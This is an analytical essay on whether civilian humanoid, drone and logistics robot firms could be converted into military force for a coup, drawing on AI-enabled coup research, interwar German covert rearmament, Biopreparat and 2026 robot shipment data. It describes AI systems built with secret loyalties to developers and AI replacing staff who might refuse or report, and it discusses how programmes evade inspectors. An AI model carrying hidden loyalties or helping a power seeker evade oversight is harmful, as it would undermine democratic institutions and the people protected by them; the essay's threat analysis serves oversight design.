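# Civilian robot and drone industries as a route to military force

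## The argument and its premises

Making robots and drones for warehouses, farms, deliveries and homes is becoming an ordinary business. In the last few years, some writers on AI and security have argued that a person or small group could use such a business to gain military force, by lawfully and openly building up machines, factories and money and later turning them against a government.

The objection is that software cannot use physical force on its own. People who fear that AI could take over a country, or help someone else do it, usually start by imagining a system that plans, hacks and persuades better than any human. The powerful system that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* has no body. It can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory design new ones, but somebody still has to build them.

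In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI in May 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He used the atomic bomb as an example. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a bomb, but he couldn't build one alone. That took the Manhattan Project, with tens of thousands of workers and billions of dollars, and in 1945 President Truman, not the physicists, decided how to use the result. Lee did not think robots could replace such a workforce, because there were too few of them, most could do only one job in one factory, and they needed people to repair them. He allowed that this might change over several decades, but thought that would leave plenty of time to change course.

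One reply is that Lee had in mind a rogue program that starts with nothing, whereas the founder of a robot company starts with staff, loans, factory sites and the protection of the law. Slow and visible building is also a safeguard only if the people watching see something to stop. A secret army alarms whoever finds it, but a new robot factory is publicly celebrated and possibly subsidized. On this view, commercial building could be slow and visible without anyone trying to stop it.

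Estimates differ on how long it would take to mass-produce capable humanoid robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee estimates that going from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable humanoids would take ten to twenty years. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, replies that manufacturers already make humanoids in the thousands or tens of thousands, and that software is probably a bigger limitation than hardware. If Cotra is right, robots that companies bought for modest civilian work could become far more capable without new hardware, which would strongly support the argument.

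### Coups, dual use and the machines in question

A power seeker is a person or small group trying to control or coerce a state without lawful authority. Coercion means using force, or the threat of it, to make people or institutions comply. It ranges from blocking a building to fighting an army. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a few people, usually from inside the state.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes two main kinds of coup in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, senior officers send units to occupy important buildings, intimidate likely opponents and announce over the radio that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the courts, legislature and other checks on his power until none remain. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which went from a healthy democracy to authoritarian rule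 this way.

A military coup can succeed with few soldiers. Davidson, following the political scientist Naunihal Singh, argues that soldiers do not want to fight one another and want to be on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince every unit that the others have already accepted the new order. If a tenth of an army manages that, the rest may stand by even if most of them dislike the new rulers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites the 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, in which 60 troops deposed the president, and the 1981 coup in Ghana, which ten soldiers carried out.

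Dual use means having both civilian and military applications. A finished machine can be dual-use, and so can its parts and the factories that make them. Vision of Humanity reports that the four-legged robots, aircraft and boats that armies send to fight draw on the same manufacturing base as civilian robots and share their batteries, sensors and actuators (the motors that move a joint or a rotor). Latent capacity means machines, factories, skills and money that are not military now but could become so.

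The argument covers humanoid robots, drones, logistics robots, and self-driving cars and trucks. A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with arms and usually legs. Its makers intend it for places designed around people, so in principle it can use the same doors, tools and vehicles as a human worker. Drones fly and carry small loads. Logistics robots range from warehouse carts to the sidewalk robots of the company Starship, which Lee describes as boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. These machines would differ greatly in how well they could fight, but military force also requires a lot of work besides fighting. According to Vision of Humanity, most military robots will scout, clear mines and carry supplies, and some of that work is close to what civilian robots do.

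### From AI-enabled coups to a reserve army of robots

An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure of power by a few people who use AI systems in place of the many human helpers a coup has needed. The standard account is by Davidson and colleagues, published in April 2025. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI that surpasses the best human experts could remove that dependence. They name three things that would make a coup more likely. Institutions might staff themselves with AI systems that obey one leader. Developers might build a secret loyalty to themselves into systems that other people use. Or a few people might keep the strongest tools for planning, hacking and designing weapons to themselves.

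They then describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A head of state could make the army's robots obey him personally. A developer could sell the army systems with a hidden loyalty. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over the army's machines. In these three cases the robots belong to the state's own military, and the plot has to wait until the generals have deployed them. In the fourth, the plotter builds a new force and so does not depend on the generals.

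Davidson and colleagues address an objection like Lee's. They write that building a significant force today is "inherently slow and visible", and that a government would shut down a private army long before it mattered. They answer that AI could do the design work and eventually the manufacturing, with no human staff to raise the alarm. A head of state might abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard, or an executive at an AI company with a near monopoly might develop broad industrial dominance, creating capacity that could be "rapidly converted into military force when challenged".

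A short scenario illustrates the second possibility. An AI company automates its own research and then the rest of its work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones. The robots do no fighting themselves; the drones neutralise key officials and patrol the capital.

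The authors say little about civilian industry beyond that paragraph, the scenario and two footnotes. They emphasize military robots. They think a chief executive who set out directly to build a secret force would take a riskier and less plausible path than one who first became dominant in business. They also set aside the possibility that the company outgrows the rest of the economy and lawfully buys control of most of the country's resources, without needing force.

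In the AXRP interview, Davidson calls a corporate coup "more of a speculative idea" because history has so few precedents. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own products to take over a country, and gives two reasons: the weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and a state buys from several suppliers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous machines would weaken the first obstacle, and a monopoly would weaken the second. Other writers put even less weight on new robot forces. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* treats control over the army's own AI as a main route to a power grab, and calls rapidly building a secret military force "even more sci-fi". A LessWrong post with the same title says drone armies could replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and adds robot armies only "more speculatively".

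RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, makes the boldest version of the argument in *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026). It argues that humanoids learn new jobs through software updates, so a workforce that can change roles "in an afternoon" can become a security force just as quickly. It expects an economy that runs on robots to have millions or tens of millions of them, more than the number of soldiers in any human army in history, and concludes that no one would need to raise a separate army because "the workforce is the reserve". RethinkX also cites the car plants that switched to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and reasons that robots which can build robots will let a nation expand its army as fast as its labour force. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) uses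 similar language to warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary.

RethinkX then substantially qualifies this claim. It uses "army" to mean the capacity for one, and combat still requires weapons, hardening (making a machine tough enough to keep working under attack) and secure command and control, none of which a software update can provide. So the afternoon is at best the time needed to give a robot new tasks such as guarding a gate or watching a street, which are mild forms of coercion. Davidson also calls the one-for-one replacement of human soldiers with robots "just a simplification". He expects a real automated force to consist of hundreds of different systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and thinks it might be very hard for a company to secretly keep control of all of it.

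RethinkX is writing about nations rather than a power seeker, and a nation's robots belong to thousands of owners. Its list of dangers includes the seizure of privately owned robots, but a government could do this to a power seeker as easily as the reverse. The article states its view clearly but offers little evidence for it. Its current examples are of armies fitting weapons to commercial robot dogs, and armies have the armourers, budgets and lawful authority to do so.

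### Six premises

For a power seeker with a company, as opposed to a nation with an economy, the argument needs six premises.

1. A civilian business can grow large enough for its machines, factories and money to count in a contest with a state. The ambition exists: The Autopian's *Tesla’s Quarterly Earnings Call Ends With Discussion About What’s Most Important* lists a million Optimus humanoids among the targets in Elon Musk's pay plan. The pace is less certain. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, expect years to pass between a perfect humanoid and the first few million, and guess that self-replicating robot factories might at first double the number of robots in about a year.

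2. Its growth raises no alarm. The civilian purpose serves as cover, meaning a real or pretended reason that keeps others from seeing or acting on a military one. Openness itself can look harmless. Musk spoke of building a "robot army" on an earnings call in October 2025, as The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* reported, while asking shareholders for a bigger stake in a company that makes worker robots. Nothing in the remark pointed to a military plan.

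3. Fleets convert quickly. Fleet conversion means turning machines already built and in use to coercive tasks.

4. Factories convert quickly. Factory conversion means switching production lines from civilian goods to military ones.

5. The power seeker keeps command throughout. What counts is operational control, the practical ability to make a machine act or stop, whoever owns it. Employees, customers, suppliers and shareholders may all have some. Musk himself wanted votes enough for "strong influence" but not so many that shareholders could not fire him, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025).

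6. Oversight notices too late, or notices and cannot act. The measure here is warning time, the time between the first detectable sign of conversion and the moment the converted force can be used.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

Seizing a state in this way requires a large enough force, command over it and a failure of oversight. The size needed is harder to estimate than the coup record suggests. Ten men were enough in Ghana, but they were soldiers, so other soldiers could believe that the army had changed sides. A company's machines at the parliament would look like an attack from outside. By Singh's reasoning, the army would then have less reason to stand aside, so a power seeker with no allies in the armed forces would probably need much more force than the plotters in Dahomey or Ghana did.

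Conversion must also be quick, but fleets and factories can substitute for each other. In the RethinkX picture, a very large fleet that changes tasks fast could make up for slow factories. In the scenario of Davidson and colleagues, the military force comes from the factories, and the existing robots matter only as labour. If both fleets and factories are slow to convert, the state has time to respond.

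The argument can work without the premise that growth raises no alarm. In that same scenario, the government does notice, and its attempt to break up the company triggers the conversion. Davidson and colleagues give reasons why an alarmed government may still fail to stop the company. Antitrust suits often take years, American law tolerates a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively, and a rich company can delay new legislation or hide its strength in subsidiaries. The argument still works if the government is alarmed but slow, though it then depends entirely on the premise about oversight.

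Whether a conversion happens "quickly" therefore depends on how fast the response is. A three-month conversion is fast compared with an antitrust suit but slow compared with an army that can occupy a factory in a day. Oversight fails if noticing, deciding and acting together take longer than the warning time.

That leaves four conditions, all of which must hold: size, command, failed oversight, and fast conversion of either fleets or factories. If they were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be 24 per cent; at 50 per cent each, it would be about 6 per cent. In the AXRP interview, Davidson similarly multiplies a couple of uncertain steps to reach roughly 10 per cent for an AI-enabled coup of any kind in the United States, a number he calls "very made up". The joint chance of the four conditions is higher than the simple product because they are not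 independent. Better AI would help the business grow, let its robots learn new tasks and leave fewer employees in a position to refuse an order.

Disruption is a weaker conclusion and requires much weaker premises. Vermeer and colleagues grade the harm that hostile use of robots could do, from stalking and threatening individuals, through assaults and mass-casualty events, up to general warfare. The lower grades would require only a moderate fleet, quick repurposing and a few hours of control, without converting a factory or dominating an industry. Even a competent government might respond too late to prevent the damage. The person in control also need not own the robots. Vermeer and colleagues are mainly concerned with hijackers, who would not have to build the business themselves.

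A power seeker who wants lasting control of the state has to keep people complying after the takeover. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because dissatisfaction was so widespread. The officers had the guns but needed the rest of society to keep the country running. He thinks sufficiently capable AI might replace some of that cooperation, but that takes far more than a fleet of robots that can block a street.

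## Secret programmes, disguised programmes and open capacity

The second premise was that a robot company's growth raises no alarm because its civilian purpose serves as cover. "Cover" can mean three things, some much harder to see through than others.

In a secret programme, the organisers hide the activity itself, so outsiders do not know that a factory, training camp or fund exists. In a disguised programme, outsiders can see the organisation, but it passes off its military work as civilian. Open capacity is a real civilian industry that does no military work, though somebody could convert it later. Secret and disguised programmes leave evidence that a good inspector may find, such as false accounts or a flying school that teaches bombing. Open capacity may leave none, because a factory looks the same whether or not its owner plans to convert it.

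The argument about robot companies depends on their capacity being open, at least until conversion to military use starts. Germany is the obvious historical test, because it rebuilt an air force between the world wars behind an airline, flying schools and sports clubs. But Germany used secret programmes, disguised programmes and open capacity at the same time, and only part of what it did resembles a robot company.

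### The German air force before 1935

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed in 1919, forbade Germany to have a military or naval air force. Its air clauses also required Germany to hand over its military aircraft, engines and bombs (US Department of State, *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*). Germany could not resume building civil aircraft until May 1922.

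The Allies then had to decide what a civil aircraft was, and wrote nine rules that distinguished it from a military one by what it could do, so they did not have to work out what its owner intended. The Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922) reported that the rules limited weight, size, speed and engine power, and that Germany would have to destroy any machine that exceeded the limits. In a statement archived in Papers Past, Laurent Eynac, the French under-secretary for air, gave the speed limit as 170 kilometres an hour and listed other limits on altitude, fuel and cargo. The rules also covered any aircraft able to fly without a pilot, which today would include every delivery drone.

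German manufacturers objected at once. The director of their association argued in *German Aircraft* (Papers Past, July 1922) that no sharp line yet existed between military and civil aircraft. He added that aeroplanes need spare engine power to fly safely in bad weather, so a cap on power would make airliners more dangerous. Some firms were already arranging for companies in neutral countries to build their designs.

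In March 1924 Germany asked for looser limits, arguing that aviation had progressed. The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament in 1925 that the Allied experts had unanimously recommended changes (Hansard, *German aviation restrictions*). The speed limit rose to 180 kilometres an hour and the permitted load from 600 to 900 kilograms. A year later the Allies dropped the limits. According to Correll's *The Semi-Secret Birth of the Luftwaffe* (2014), the Germans had invoked a clause that applied the same standards to every aircraft operating in the country, and threatened to use it against British and French airliners.

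In return for the Allies dropping the limits, Germany confirmed in May 1926 that it would have no military air force. Over the next six years no more than 36 soldiers and sailors could hold pilot's licences, and Germany had to keep lists of aircraft factories, engines and pilots for the League of Nations. The Allied committee that had supervised German aviation closed in September 1926, as the US Department of State's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)* records.

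Luft Hansa, Germany's national airline, made its first flights in April 1926. The government had created it by forcing the country's two largest airlines to merge, and controlled it through subsidies. It was a real airline, which carried 56,268 passengers in its first year and more than 250,000 in 1938, but it was also useful to the army. Gordon's *Long-Term Deception* (2018) describes how the defence ministry used false job descriptions to place 120 former military pilots in Luft Hansa and in several "advertising squadrons". Papers Past's *An Air-Service Question* reports that in April 1926 Germany also openly asked the Allies to let former air force officers work in commercial aviation.

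Other organisations were closer to disguised programmes. The DVS, or German Air Transport School, opened in 1925 as a school for commercial pilots but also trained military ones. According to Gordon, pilots who had finished commercial training went on to Lipetsk in Soviet Russia, where the army tested fighters and taught combat flying beyond the inspectors' reach. Lipetsk was a fully secret programme. The army "discharged" officers for the length of their stay there and passed off the aircraft it flew in as mail planes.

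After Hitler took power in 1933, a new German Air Sports Association absorbed the country's private flying clubs. It officially promoted sport, but it used gliders to train future military pilots while they were still civilians, and its ranks ran from airman to the equivalent of a lieutenant general. ADL, a German aviation-history group, notes that the registrars of civil aircraft also gave numbers to true military types, but generally did not publish those numbers.

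Two aircraft show how hard it could be to tell a disguised programme from open capacity. The Heinkel He 111 entered service with Luft Hansa as a ten-passenger airliner, and Gordon explains that its designers had put a smoking lounge amidships, where a bomb bay would go. According to Correll, Willy Messerschmitt worked out the key elements of his Bf 109 fighter in an earlier sports and touring plane. The lounge was a deliberate preparation for war, but the touring plane may have been either that or simply good engineering that later proved useful, and an inspector could not have told which by looking at it.

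In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force. Correll says it had about 1,800 aircraft at the start of that year, fewer than the Nazis implied, and that Germany built 36 aircraft in 1932 and 5,606 in 1937. So most of the growth came after Hitler controlled the state. Before that, the airline and the schools had mainly provided trained people, designs and managers. Erhard Milch, who had run Luft Hansa since 1926, moved to the new Air Ministry in 1933 and helped build the air force from there.

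### Inspectors in 7,000 factories

The Allies had a harder job on the ground, where Germany had to restrict its manufacture of new weapons as well as surrender existing ones. Inspectors found this difficult to check, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), because many of Germany's roughly 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. The Allies could not simply strip the factories, because Germany argued that it needed them to pay reparations.

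The inspectors had orders to distinguish machinery for general use from machinery specially intended for war material, such as lathes for making gun barrels, but many machines could do both. One firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under the guise of railway development. Much of Germany's stock of machine tools survived, so the inspectors had to keep returning unannounced to check that nobody had converted a factory since the last visit.

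There were too few inspectors for that. Correll counts 1,200 for land forces, about one for every six factories. Gordon reports more than 800 inspections in six weeks in the autumn of 1924. At that pace, inspecting all 7,000 factories once would have taken about a year, even if every visit had been to a factory.

A liaison office in the German defence ministry also obstructed the visits, and factories often knew that inspectors were coming. The inspectors wasted time on rumours, including one that baby carriages could be reassembled into machine guns. Correll writes that when Germans physically attacked inspectors, the Allies demanded no more than apologies and fines.

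On 31 January 1927 the Allies withdrew the inspectors from Germany, but the machine tools remained. Foreign governments then had to rely on military attachés, and the German authorities generally controlled where the attachés travelled.

### What came out, and what happened next

Parts of the programme repeatedly became public. In a speech to the Reichstag, the German parliament, in December 1926, the former chancellor Philipp Scheidemann condemned the army's secret work with the Soviet army and right-wing groups. The speech was badly received outside his own Social Democratic Party, and the defence minister kept his post.

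The next disclosure came through Phoebus, the third-largest film producer in Germany. Walter Lohmann, a navy captain who managed secret funds, had invested heavily in the company, partly because he hoped to place agents in its foreign offices. The funds included about 100 million gold marks from the illegal sale of ships and submarines meant for scrap. Lohmann also used them to buy a bank and a bacon company, and to pay for submarine design, a seaplane unit and an aircraft works whose "civilian" models performed much like other countries' military ones.

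Phoebus, a film studio that an arms inspector would have had no reason to visit, ran out of money in 1927. Kurt Wenkel, a business journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, had been wondering how it had stayed in business for so long. A former employee told him about Lohmann's investments, and he published the story that August.

The government threatened prosecutions for treason, and the articles disappeared from circulation. Officials blamed the business dealings on one subordinate and concealed the rearmament behind them. The defence minister resigned and the head of the navy lost his post. Lohmann retired without a trial, because a trial might have revealed the rest. Secret rearmament then expanded, and secret auditors monitored the spending.

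Journalists who went further faced prosecution. In March 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne* ran an article by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer writing under a pseudonym, that described military work at a Luft Hansa unit on the coast and at a Berlin airfield. The government took two years to bring charges. More details might leak if it did nothing, but a prosecution would amount to admitting that the military work existed.

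In November 1931 a court tried Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, in a closed trial. The prosecution's witnesses testified that the article was true. The defence wanted to prove that foreign governments had known about these activities for years, but the judges refused to hear any of its 19 witnesses. They sentenced both men to 18 months in prison. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served 227 days before an amnesty freed him.

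Given this evidence, the cover probably fooled few people about what Germany was doing. It did not fool the inspectors. Gordon writes that they concluded in their final report that Germany had never meant to disarm and had done everything in its power to evade them. They had no single conclusive proof, and London and Paris seem to have ignored them. In March 1925, a British minister had already told an MP that it would be "inadvisable" to say how many German munitions factories were at work while the Allies were still studying an inspection report (Hansard, 1925).

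Correll thinks Germany's rivals should have been less shocked in 1935 than they were. Gordon cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who found that British estimates of German air strength were consistently low in the 1930s. Her explanation is that higher estimates would have obliged the government to act, which officials did not want to do. Gordon calls this explanation very plausible, though by his own account the estimates later became too high within months, partly because the Germans staged mass flypasts of transport planes repainted to look like bombers.

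The cover did hide the scale of rearmament. After the inspectors left, Germany built airfields in districts where attachés seldom travelled, and in 1932 the defence ministry began classifying its officer lists, which would have shown more officers than the treaty allowed. Foreign governments could tell that Germany was rearming but not how far it had got, and a minister who preferred to wait could point out that the evidence was incomplete. These governments had enough warning time, since eight years passed between the inspectors' departure and the announcement of the air force.

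A government that suspected a robot company on its own territory would be in a better position than Britain was, because it could send police to the company's headquarters. Britain would have had to enforce the treaty against another state and risk war. The government might still be tempted to wait, especially if the company employed many people and had broken no law.

### Biopreparat and nuclear latency

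The Soviet Union ran a disguised programme on a much larger scale. Soon after signing the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat did some of that work, but it also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people.

Western governments had suspicions, particularly after anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979 and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. They learned how big the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. The Soviet government kept denying it, and in 1991 let British and American experts tour several sites but explained away what they saw. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that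 the programme had existed.

This disguise held up better than the German one because the convention provided for no inspectors and no Soviet journalist could have published what Wenkel did. Equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so photographs of a plant proved little, and exposing the programme took somebody who had worked there. If Davidson and colleagues are right that AI could replace the staff who might otherwise raise the alarm, a robot company could operate with very few employees and therefore very few potential defectors.

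Biopreparat was nonetheless doing forbidden work, so a closer parallel to open capacity is nuclear latency: having the plants, materials and skills to make nuclear weapons without having made any. Japan, the usual example, owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel, most of it stored in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, assumes that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

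Japanese governments have always said that their plutonium is for fuel. But an internal Foreign Ministry paper from 1969 recommended that Japan keep the economic and technical means to make nuclear weapons, while not having any for the time being. Japan's reactors would have looked the same without that recommendation.

The IAEA can monitor Japan's nuclear material without determining Japan's intentions. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers and put cameras in storage rooms so that they would notice if any went missing. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further and limited the capacity itself. Iran and the other governments never agreed on the purpose of Iran's uranium enrichment, but they agreed to cap the enrichment level and the stockpile to increase the warning time. Under the caps, making enough material for one bomb would take about a year instead of two or three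 months. The United States left the agreement in 2018.

This sort of accounting works less well for robots than for plutonium. Plutonium is rare, inspectors can weigh it, and physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Motors, batteries and cameras are common, and no fixed number of robots makes a company a threat to a state.

### Organisers without a state

A fair objection is that all of these organisers were states or had a state's protection. The German defence ministry paid for its training through inflated budget requests for parts and labour. German courts jailed people who wrote about it, and the Soviet government provided a base abroad. The owner of a robot company has to raise money from customers and investors, and faces courts, tax inspectors and journalists he does not control.

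Private people can hide military equipment. Gordon describes how the Dutch aircraft maker Anthony Fokker smuggled 120 fighters and 400 engines out of Germany by train after the First World War, largely to save his business, and left a few airframes behind for the inspectors to find. But defeating a government is much harder than smuggling aircraft past foreign inspectors, and groups that tried it without official protection have fared badly.

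One example is Germany's Black Reichswehr, an illegal reserve of an estimated 50,000 to 80,000 men that the army kept outside the treaty limits. In 1923 some of its members took part in a failed coup at Küstrin. The army would not shelter a force that turned on the government, and the Black Reichswehr was gone by the end of the year.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that hoped to overthrow the state, is a purely private case. It bought chemicals through companies it controlled and made the nerve agent sarin. Police found traces of sarin near its compound in late 1994 but were wary of acting against a registered religious body. In March 1995 the sect's members released the gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Police arrested its leader within two months. A private group with a civilian front was able to commit mass murder, which fits the weaker conclusion about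 disruption, but it never came close to governing Japan.

The objection is much stronger against secret and disguised programmes than against open capacity. German officers needed protection from the time they trained their first military pilot, because the treaty banned such training. A company that builds warehouse robots breaks no law and needs no such protection. It would need protection once it began converting to military use, but its owner would hope to finish before the lack of it mattered. A company could also gain some protection legitimately, for instance by becoming the army's main supplier.

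### Three identical robot firms

A thought experiment helps to show what an observer can and cannot learn about such a company. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, make the same warehouse robots from the same parts and sell them to the same kinds of customers. Each builds 1,000 robots in its first year and doubles its output every year, so each has 31,000 in service by the end of year five.

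Alder's founder only wants to sell robots. Birch's founder has planned from the start to turn the company's robots against the government in year eight, but has told nobody and will do nothing unusual until then. Cedar's founder also only wants to sell robots until year five, when a bitter fight with regulators changes his mind.

An inspector visits all three companies in year four. She can count the robots, read the accounts, take machines apart and find out who can send them new software. From this she can estimate how much force each company could supply and who would command it. Her three reports will be identical, so she will not know which founder is dangerous. Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other, and everything she sees is equally likely in all three companies. If she thought beforehand that one robot company in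 a thousand was like Birch, she should think the same after a flawless inspection.

If she could also read minds, she would catch Birch in year four and clear the other two. She would be right to clear Cedar, because it would have no plan yet, but her approval would be worthless a year later. She would have to repeat the check for as long as the robots were in use, and again whenever somebody bought the company.

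Real founders would probably be less disciplined than Birch's. One who expected to use the robots for coercion might make them tougher than a warehouse requires, or keep a way to override the customers' controls. The He 111's smoking lounge was a choice of this kind. Such choices cost money and might attract an inspector's attention, although each could have an innocent explanation. Customers like robots that survive a fall, and a manufacturer needs some remote access to fix faults. More preparation would let Birch convert faster but would also give inspectors more to find. If it prepared nothing, there would be nothing to find, but it would be no further ahead than Alder when it decided to act.

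Once a conversion begins, Birch and Cedar will start to differ from Alder, but the signs may be weak. For example, a sign might appear in half of all converting companies and in only one honest company in a hundred. If one company in a thousand is converting, about 95 per cent of those that show the sign will be honest, so an inspector who acted on it alone would mostly raid companies like Alder.

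### Watching intentions or watching capacity

Governments can try to find out what owners intend through background checks, informants and criminal investigations. This leaves Alder largely alone. It suits secret and disguised programmes because their organisers leave payment records and witnesses, as Lohmann did. It would catch Birch only if the founder talked or wrote something down, and it could not catch Cedar before year five. The law also limits this approach, because a private wish to overthrow the government is not a crime in most democracies. A conspiracy normally takes at least two people, and a founder who relied on AI systems might not need an accomplice.

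Officials could instead look at capacity, as the Allies did in 1922, and ignore the founders' characters. They would ask how many robots one person can command, what those robots can do and how quickly the factories could switch to making other products. Any limits would apply to all three companies from the start, so Cedar would already be subject to them when its intentions changed.

This burdens Alder. German manufacturers had a real grievance about engine power, and honest robot makers would have grievances too. The nine rules also show that such limits may not last. As aircraft improved, Germany made a respectable commercial case for higher limits. The Allied experts agreed, and the limits were gone about four years after Germany had resumed building aircraft. A cap on the strength, speed or number of robots would face the same pressure every year, much of it from companies with no bad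 intentions.

Some safeguards would burden Alder much less. A government could require the customer, rather than the manufacturer, to approve every change to a robot's software. Alder would lose some convenience but could still sell as many robots as it liked, while Birch and Cedar would find it much harder to command 31,000 machines at once. The inspector could check the arrangement in year four without knowing anything about the founders, though she would need to check it again after every major software release. The requirement would not stop the factories from switching to making weapons.

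## How much force a civilian fleet could supply

A government that wanted to limit the capacity of robot companies would have to decide how many robots are too many. That depends on the task. Blocking the doors of a parliament takes far fewer machines than keeping a city under curfew, and fighting an army is harder still. The limit also depends on the type of robot, because a warehouse cart and a humanoid each count as one machine in sales figures but could do very different things in a street.

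### Humanoids in 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from about 19,000 to more than 40,000. The research firm Smart Analytics Global gives the lowest count, 19,100. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the Chinese share slightly higher than Koetsier does.

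Chinese industry groups report higher figures. One alliance reports over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The highest figure, cited in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026), is more than 40,000 from China, or 97 per cent of the world total. The group that produced this figure did not disclose how it counted.

The estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of two. Differences in what they count explain some of that gap, but probably not much. Liao reports that Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, figures that differ by less than 10 per cent. Some counts may also include machines on wheels, which Unitree leaves out of its own total.

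Counterpoint's count is the most useful of the five because it gives figures for each maker and runs to the end of September. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that makers shipped only 13,000 to 16,000 in all of 2025.

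Three Chinese companies, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, made about 75% of the third-quarter total. American companies are far behind. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025. So an American founder who wanted to use humanoids against the government would have very few today. A Chinese founder would have more, but would also have to overcome a government that funds the industry and buys many of its robots.

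Tesla could change this. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that output of Tesla's Optimus humanoid rose from a few dozen a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and about 20,000 a week eventually.

On an earnings call in October, Musk said Tesla had installed most of a production line that could make a million robots a year. Reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer", and Tesla planned to start shipping to customers in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Tesla's written update for the same quarter set no production target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). Tesla would need 19 years to build a million robots at 1,000 a week, or just under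 one year at 20,000 a week.

Most of the Optimus robots built so far have stayed inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection. They may be too unreliable to be much use yet, but a company can command robots it has kept far more easily than robots it has sold. Some forecasts would leave out robots that companies keep. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China, for instance, counts only sales to outside customers.

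### Buyers, revenue and demand

Most humanoids are still used to entertain people, do research or collect training data. Counterpoint Research puts those uses at more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance work, such as helping customers in shops, made up another 19 per cent, manufacturing 13 per cent, and warehouses and logistics 5 per cent. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent, but "commercial" could well include entertainment, such as dancing at a shop opening. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

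A robot can make money from rentals without being very good at practical work. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026) describes a livestreamer in Hangzhou who bought a humanoid for $30,000 and rents it out for about $443 a day, so it would pay for itself in 68 rental days. He still calls today's humanoids "basically oversized toys" because they cannot operate on their own. Humanoids beat human records at 100, 400 and 1,500 metres at a competition in Beijing in August, but Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) examines why factories use so few of them.

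Chinese state-owned companies have bought many humanoids, particularly for power plants and data centres, according to China Money Network's *China's Push for Humanoid Robots Faces Demand Challenges* (2026). A few dozen robots inside a power plant might be more useful to a power seeker than a thousand in theme parks.

Revenue from humanoid robots is growing fast from a low base. It was just over $500 million worldwide in 2025, and Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) forecasts $4.4 billion for 2027. AgiBot's revenue was nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, almost twice its total for 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

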